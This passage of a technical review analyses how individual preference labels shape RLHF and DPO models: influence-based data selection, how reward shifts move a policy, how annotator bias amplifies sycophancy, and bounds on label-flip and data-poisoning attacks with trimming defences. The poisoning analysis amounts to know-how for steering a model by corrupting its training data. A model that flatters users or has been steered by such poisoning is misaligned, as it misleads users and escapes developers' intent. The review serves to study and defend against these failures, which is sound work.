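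They trained two small language models on 5,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled using GPT-4's ratings. After each of five passes over the data, they scored every training comparison against 3,000 validation comparisons and divided the training data into thirds. They then continued training on each third separately and measured the results on 300 other comparisons.

| Third of the data | Test loss | Average test margin |
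|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle scores | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Highest scores | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

In the last row, the average margin improved while the loss got worse. This can happen when a few margins become very large and others shrink. For example, two comparisons that both have a margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If the margins change to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the highest third overfits to a narrow set of preferences.

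They blame noise in the validation labels, which makes extreme scores less reliable. But noise alone can't explain the result. In a simple model where the true scores and the noise are both normally distributed, the comparisons with the highest measured scores still have the highest true scores on average.

A better explanation is that the score predicts the effect of a small change in one comparison's weight, but discarding two-thirds of the data is a very large change. Adding up individual scores also favours comparisons that resemble one another, as Heo and colleagues found. A comparison the model has already learned has a score near zero, because 1 − p is small, so the middle third contains many comparisons that keep existing preferences in place.

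### A cheaper way to select comparisons

Scoring 5,000 comparisons for the larger of the two models took ten hours on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with two quantities that take five minutes to compute and need no gradients.

The first, LossDiff, is a comparison's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained further on the validation set. If the copy has taken one gradient step of size η, LossDiff is, to first order, η times the original score. The second, the implicit reward margin, is the DPO margin and does not use the validation set. The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a comparison only if both quantities fall in the middle of their ranges.

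After one pass over the data, this rule and the original score selected sets that overlapped by 77% or 78%. By the fifth pass the overlap was about 67%, close to the 64% expected from two random selections that each kept 64% of the data. The rule is therefore a fairly loose substitute for the original score.

Even so, it produced better policies. The next table shows the percentage of UltraFeedback test prompts on which an AI judge preferred the policy's response to the one the same model gave before DPO, counting ties as half a win. Each selection kept 64% of about 49,000 comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and 56% for Pythia-410M.

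| Training comparisons | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| Random selection | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| Selected by GPT-4's ratings | 80.6 | 76.8 |
| Selected by a public reward model | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| Selected by LossDiff-IRM | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| Middle range of the original score | – | 85.4 |

Training on the comparisons LossDiff-IRM kept also beat training on all of them with three other models and on three other sets of prompts. The comparisons it rejected made poor training data on their own. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.3 after training on them, although some of that drop may come from having fewer comparisons.

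The rule needs a large validation set, which here contained 12,227 comparisons. These were more useful for deciding which training data to leave out than as extra training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding them to the training data gave a score of 75.2, slightly below the 77.6 without them.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a comparison can help one model and harm another, so data quality depends partly on the model. The formula allows for this because p and d both depend on the model. For example, one model may have already learned a comparison that another has not. In their experiments, selections overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families. This evidence is indirect, because noisy scores would also make selections differ, and the study did not track how a single comparison affected two models after retraining. Luo and colleagues found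 that a ranking from a small model transferred well to larger ones, but they were choosing examples to rewrite, which may depend less on the model.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to comparisons

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, asked which comparisons make a model less trustworthy. They trained four language models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it further with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that here used a reward model.

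Averaged over the models and both methods, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, leaks of private information rose by 12%, and accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions fell by 25%. Recognition of immoral actions improved by 31%, and toxicity barely changed. Training the models to imitate the preferred responses caused most of the increase in stereotyping and most of the loss of accuracy, before any model had trained on comparisons between responses.

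Li and colleagues traced these changes by pairing each model's answers from before and after a training stage and treating the later answer as the preferred one. They used DataInf to estimate how strongly each training comparison pushed the model towards its later answers. In one comparison with an apparent link to unethical behaviour, a user asked how to steal an identity. The annotator chose the reply that recommended malware and rejected the one that asked how the user planned to do it.

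The scores are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. Li and colleagues picked the example comparisons by hand because they looked harmful, then looked up their scores, which mostly matched intuition. They also cite average scores above zero as support, but those averages should usually be positive because training on these same comparisons is what changed the models. One average for truthfulness was slightly negative at a stage that had made models less truthful. Li and colleagues attribute low averages to a few comparisons causing most of the change, but that explanation would fit almost any average. They suggest removing the worst comparisons but did not retrain a model to test this.

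The study shows that a label can be bad for one purpose and good for another. Li and colleagues used five sets of test answers, which gave five different rankings of the same comparisons. A company that deleted the comparisons most responsible for privacy leaks might also delete some that taught the model to recognise immoral actions.

### The validation set decides what counts as an error

The result depends heavily on the choice of validation set. Min and colleagues repeated the search for length errors with the same training data and reward model, but with a validation set in which annotators had preferred the longer response. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.20, which means that the planted errors now ranked among the most helpful labels. Reversing that ranking would give an AUC of 0.80 again.

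A validation set can also fail if its prompts and responses differ too much from those in the original dataset. When Min and colleagues used 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2 in which the shorter response was better, the AUC fell to 0.62, about the same as ranking labels by the model's own predicted probability. Like the original validation set, these comparisons favoured brevity, but their prompts were of different kinds and their responses came from a newer model. The number of comparisons did not cause the drop, since 50 from the original dataset were enough to detect length errors about as well as the full set.

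Random mistakes in the validation set matter much less than a consistent bias. When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of their validation labels at random, the selected comparisons still gave Llama-3.1-8B a score of 79.0, compared with 84.0 with the original labels and 77.6 with no selection. If the model is undecided about a validation comparison, a 40% chance of a wrong label shrinks that comparison's expected contribution to a fifth but doesn't change its direction, whereas a shared preference for long answers does.

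Other cleaning methods need no validation set but rely on some other standard for judging labels. The benchmark *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) includes a language model that scores both responses, a vote among public reward models, and the average margin of eight reward models trained on the data itself. The first two depend on the preferences of whoever trained those models. The third treats the majority view in the dataset as correct, so it would miss a bias that most annotators share.

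If a company set aside a random sample of its own comparisons for validation, as Fein and Aranguiz-Dias did, the influence scores would not reveal a bias that runs through all the labels. At the minimiser, the average gradient over the training data is close to zero when λ is small. A random sample from the same annotators has nearly the same average gradient, apart from chance differences and the effects of overfitting, so the scores would mostly reflect those two things. To find labels that reward flattery, the company needs new labels from people who have learned to resist flattery, on prompts like those in the training data.

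## How does a shift in the reward model change the policy trained on it?

Correcting fifty labels changes the company's reward model, but users only see the chatbot that the company trains against it. If policy training worked perfectly, an exact formula would describe how a change in reward alters the chatbot's behaviour. Combining that formula with the influence formula would link a single label to the finished policy.

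### The best policy for a given reward

Developers usually train the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π₀. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π(A|x) = π₀(A|x) exp(r(x, A)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how DPO follows from this equation. Solving it for r gives β log[π/π₀] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and β log[π/π₀] is the score in the DPO loss.

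A reward gap between two responses multiplies their odds by exp(gap/β). A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 if β = 1 and by about 22,000 if β = 0.1.

### From a change in reward to a change in behaviour

Suppose an edit changes the reward of each response by Δ(x, A). To find the effect, introduce the change gradually, using the reward r + tΔ with t rising from 0. Taking the logarithm of the optimal policy and differentiating at t = 0 gives

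d log π(A|x)/dt = [Δ(x, A) − Δ̄(x)]/β,

where Δ̄(x) is the policy's average of Δ for that prompt. This average comes from Z(x). A response therefore becomes more likely only if its reward rises by more than the average.

Let f be any property of a response, such as its length, or a score of 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Multiplying the derivative above by π(A|x)f(A) and summing over responses gives

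d(average of f)/dt = Cov(f, Δ)/β.

The covariance is over the current policy's responses to one prompt. For a set of prompts, one averages the covariances.

If an edit raises the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount c, the covariance is zero and the policy stays the same. This holds for any c because the factor exp(c/β) also appears in Z(x) and cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the result for any reward change that depends only on the prompt. Comparisons cannot determine such a constant, but the policy doesn't depend on it.

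The last step is to insert the reward model's own shift. In a linear reward model, flipping a comparison with feature difference d shifts the parameters by about −(1/n)H⁻¹d. The reward of response A then changes by −(1/n)φ(x, A)ᵀH⁻¹d, and the average of f changes by about

−(1/(nβ)) Cov(f, φ)ᵀH⁻¹d,

where Cov(f, φ) lists the covariance of f with each feature. For a removal, multiply by 1 − p. This is the earlier influence formula with Cov(f, φ)/β in place of the gradient of f. The company could therefore rank all 100,000 comparisons by their estimated effect on flattery without training another policy.

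To first order, the effects of several flips add up. Fifty flips that each increase flattery by the same amount have fifty times the effect of one, while fifty with random signs typically have about seven times the effect (√50). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction between independent errors, which tend to average out, and a systematic shift in raters' judgements, which can persist through the reward model into the policy.

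### How β magnifies an edit

Suppose responses A and B are equally likely and have equal rewards, and an edit opens a reward gap of 0.1 in A's favour. The covariance between "the response is A" and the reward change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025. The covariance formula divides this by β to give the approximate increase in A's probability, 0.025/β. A's exact new probability is σ(0.1/β).

| β | Estimated probability of A | Exact probability of A |
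|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.99995 |

The estimate breaks down when the change in reward is large compared with β. An exact version exists because the new optimal policy is the old one reweighted by exp(Δ/β). The average of f changes by

Cov(f, e^(Δ/β)) / (average of e^(Δ/β)).

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity for the shift from a reference policy to a trained one, and the algebra is the same for the shift between two trained policies. The company could sample responses from its current chatbot, score them with the old and new reward models, and reweight them. This works unless a few samples end up with nearly all the weight.

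The exact formula matters most for rare responses. If a flattering response has probability 0.001, an edit raises its reward by 0.5, and β = 0.1, the covariance formula gives a new probability of 0.006, while the exact formula gives 0.129.

A smaller β magnifies only some edits, because it also concentrates the policy on fewer responses, which reduces the covariance. In the earlier record of eight wins and two losses, changing one win to a loss lowers the reward gap from 1.386 to 0.847. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, A's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.7 with β = 1, but only from 0.999999 to 0.9998 with β = 0.1. A small β therefore makes the policy very sensitive to edits that affect near-ties and less sensitive to edits that leave a clear winner.

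*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that, without any penalty, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal policy from one response to another when the two are tied. An entropy bonus of strength α, which rewards randomness, removes this jump. If each response counts as a single choice, the probability of any set of responses can change by at most the largest change in any response's reward divided by 2α. The same bound holds for a KL penalty, with β in place of α, because the reference policy only adds a fixed amount to each response's score. In the example above, the edit could raise A's reward and lower B's by 0.05 each. The bound would then be 0.025 for β = 1 and 0.25 for β = 0.1, only slightly more than the actual changes.

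*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training with noisy automatic grading. Any positive KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing completely onto bad answers, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to collapse as the penalty coefficient β shrinks.

### From biased annotators to a flattering policy

Shapira and colleagues studied when annotators' bias makes a chatbot agree with users' false beliefs. If β is large, agreement becomes more common when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when annotators' log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive on average.

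The average log-odds can be negative even if annotators usually choose agreement. Suppose annotators compare one agreeing response with ten equally likely corrections. They choose agreement 60% of the time against nine of the corrections and 1% of the time against the tenth. Overall, they choose agreement 54% of the time, but its reward is 0.095 below the average correction's because the large negative log-odds against the tenth correction outweigh the small positive log-odds against the other nine. With a small β, the highest rewards in each group matter more than the averages, so the direction of the effect can reverse.

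To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Taking more samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, so the difference in average reward predicted whether agreement would increase or decrease. They did not edit any labels, so the experiment does not test how much a given edit would change a policy.

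### Why real training departs from the optimum

The closed form holds only if the policy can assign any probability to any response, as *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a reward change on one prompt can alter its responses to others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses pass-or-fail rewards and predicts that, when the network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small β pushes training towards policies that produce only a few of the valid answers. The closed form is therefore least reliable at small β, where it predicts the largest effects.

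Training also stops after a limited number of samples. The flattering response with probability 0.001 appears about once in a thousand samples, so a short training run may never generate it and therefore never reinforce it, even though the optimal policy would produce it 13% of the time.

Policy training also generates its own data. In each round, the current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the policy. If an edit changes the policy in one round, it also changes the responses in the next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) avoids this feedback by measuring influence within a single round.

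Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow the influence of one of the policy's own training samples across rounds. Let s be the derivative of the parameters with respect to the sample's weight, and s₀ its value at the start of the current round. Each update replaces s with

(I − ηH)s + Bs₀.

The first term is the same as in unrolling. The matrix B accounts for the change in the data that the policy generates. Liu and colleagues tested the formula on two simulated robots over two rounds of training, generating new data each time they retrained. Including B barely changed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which was 0.191 and 0.218 without B and 0.192 and 0.218 with it. But all the correlations were low, and two rounds of robot control may be weak evidence about a long training run for a chatbot.

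The further effect could be larger if the company also collects new comparisons of the new policy's responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the old policy's responses becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from them. Retraining the reward model on reweighted old comparisons improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback made policies less likely to exploit its errors, though the gains diminished. New comparisons could therefore correct the damage from fifty bad labels, or worsen it if the same annotators make the same mistake about the new responses.

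### How many flips a target policy requires

Someone who chooses which labels to change can make the effects of those changes add up. A few theorems bound how much such a person can achieve. They assume a log-linear policy, as in the earlier label-flip proof for DPO, with feature vectors of norm at most 1. In the DPO results, regularisation pulls θ towards the reference policy's parameters θ₀ instead of towards zero.

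Yang and colleagues consider a target policy with parameters θ†. For DPO to end there, the flips must cancel the gradient ∇J(θ†) of the original objective. Each flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector, whose length is at most 2β/n because a feature difference is no longer than 2. The number of flips must therefore be at least

n‖∇J(θ†)‖/(2β).

With 100,000 comparisons, β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.0002, reaching the target requires flipping at least 100 labels, whichever ones are chosen.

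This bound allows for the possibility that every flip pushes in the same direction. Yang and colleagues also give certificates that take the actual directions into account. Let b be the largest change that any one flip makes to n∇J, and let c be the largest cosine, ignoring its sign, between the effects of two flips. Then K flips can change n∇J by at most

b√(K + cK(K − 1)).

If n‖∇J(θ†)‖ is larger than this bound, no set of K flips can reach the target. With b = 0.2 and K = 50, the bound is 10 if c = 1, 3.4 if c = 0.1 and 1.4 if c = 0. A large dataset probably contains at least two nearly parallel comparisons. These put c close to 1, which makes this certificate no better than the simple bound. Another certificate uses √K times the largest singular value of the matrix of flip effects. One pair of similar comparisons barely changes that value.

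A failed certificate does not show that K flips would succeed. (The search for votes that reverse a ranking, by contrast, could prove that a reversal was possible but not that it was impossible.) Each certificate also covers only one target policy, so to show that fifty flips cannot make its chatbot flatter users, the company would have to rule out every flattering policy.

### How many comparisons someone would have to add

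*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that add comparisons to the preference data. It assumes linear rewards, log-linear policies, and an attacker who can write a pair of responses with any desired feature difference.

Let w be the reward parameters for which the target policy is optimal. If the company trains a reward model and then a policy with a KL penalty, their result implies that

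n‖w‖(2 + λ‖w‖)/0.28

added comparisons are enough. This assumes that the total penalty strength, nλ, stays fixed as the dataset grows. (The 0.28 is the maximum of t/(1 + e^t).) For ‖w‖ = 1 and a small λ, that is about 720,000 comparisons, seven times the company's dataset. The number offers no reassurance, because it is an upper bound on the minimum and far fewer might do.

For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the target must be matched almost exactly, an attacker has to add at least about

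n(λ‖θ† − θ₀‖²/0.28 − 1)

comparisons. The −1 allows for the possibility that all the existing comparisons already help the attacker. With λ = 0.01, the bound is negative, and so says nothing, unless the target's parameters are more than 5.3 away from the reference policy's.

### Training that limits the damage

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defender knows only that at most K labels are wrong. Flipping a comparison's label changes its gradient by an amount of size β‖d‖, whichever label is correct. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest β‖d‖, and Soft-Trim-K gives them less weight.

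For Trim-K, let S be the sum of the K largest values of β‖d‖, and let δ be the next largest. Whichever K labels are wrong, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full, correct dataset by at most

(S + Kδ)/n + Kδ/(n − K).

The first term covers the information lost by trimming, and the second covers wrong labels that remain. The bound divided by the smallest curvature limits the distance between the two sets of parameters at every step of training. The average KL divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of that limit. The proof assumes that the policy is log-linear, that training stays in a bounded region, and that there are at most K flips.

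This guarantee limits the damage but does not show that trimming helps, because with no defence, K flips change the gradient by at most S/n, which is always less than the bound for Trim-K. A sharper version of the bound uses the actual loss from trimming and can be much smaller.

The evidence that trimming helps is experimental. Yang, Xu and Lai flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and measured the resulting policy's KL divergence from one trained on the correct labels. When they flipped the comparisons with the largest β‖d‖, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This test strongly favours trimming, since Trim-K removes exactly those comparisons. When they instead chose flips to move the policy towards a target, the divergence was 0.130 for regularised DPO and only slightly lower, at 0.118, for Trim-K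 with the same regularisation.

When fewer labels are flipped, the defence could do more harm than the flips. Fifty wrong labels in 100,000 are 0.05% of the data, far below the 20–30% at which the regularised defences beat DPO on all three datasets in the study. Trimming also discards pairs of very different responses, which can be among the most informative.

### Reward model or DPO?

For log-linear policies, DPO with regularisation λ produces exactly the same policy as a reward model with regularisation λ/β² followed by perfect policy training, so any edit to the labels has the same effect on both. If the reward model has parameters w, the best policy under the KL penalty has parameters θ = θ₀ + w/β. Substituting w = β(θ − θ₀) into the DPO loss turns it into the reward model's loss, and turns the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² into (λ/(2β²))‖w‖².

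The routes differ if the developer uses the same λ for both, because DPO's regularisation is then effectively 100 times as strong when β = 0.1. The next table shows the effect of flipping one win to a loss in the record of eight wins and two losses, with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability.

| Training | Log-odds of A, before and after | Probability of A, before and after |
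|---|---|---|
| Reward model, λ = 0.01 | 13.07, 8.09 | 0.999998, 0.9997 |
| DPO, λ = 0.01 | 2.40, 1.60 | 0.917, 0.832 |
| DPO, λ = 0.0001 | 13.07, 8.09 | 0.999998, 0.9997 |

With equal λ, the flip changes the log-odds much less under DPO but changes the probability much more, because the DPO policy's probability starts closer to 1/2.

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to manipulate, relative to the reward-model route, as the target moves away from the reference policy. They compare their lower bound for DPO with their upper bound for reward models, using the same λ for both. These bounds can be inconclusive. With λ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and a target at distance 10, manipulating DPO takes at least 2.6n added comparisons and manipulating the reward-model route takes at most 7.2n, so either could be easier to manipulate. Any advantage DPO has under these assumptions comes from its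 stronger regularisation, and a reward model with regularisation λ/β² would share it.

The covariance formula has a counterpart for policies trained directly on data. The gradient of the average of f is the covariance between f and ∇log π, which one can estimate from the policy's own responses. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to estimate how each demonstration affects the success rate of a robot trained by imitation. On a simulated benchmark, policies reached state-of-the-art performance when trained on less than a third of the demonstrations, chosen by these estimates. With DPO, the company could estimate a label's effect on flattery in the same way, but it would need the curvature of the whole policy.

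In real networks, the two methods are not exactly equivalent. Training against a reward model generates new responses and reinforces those with high scores, so it can find and reinforce responses that the reward model overrates because of a bad label, even if they are unlike any in the comparisons. DPO trains only on the responses in the dataset, so a bad label affects other responses only through the parameters they share. A separate reward model has the advantage that it can be inspected before the policy is trained again. The company can score a sample of the chatbot's responses before and after correcting the fifty labels, and see whether flattering responses lose reward relative to the others.
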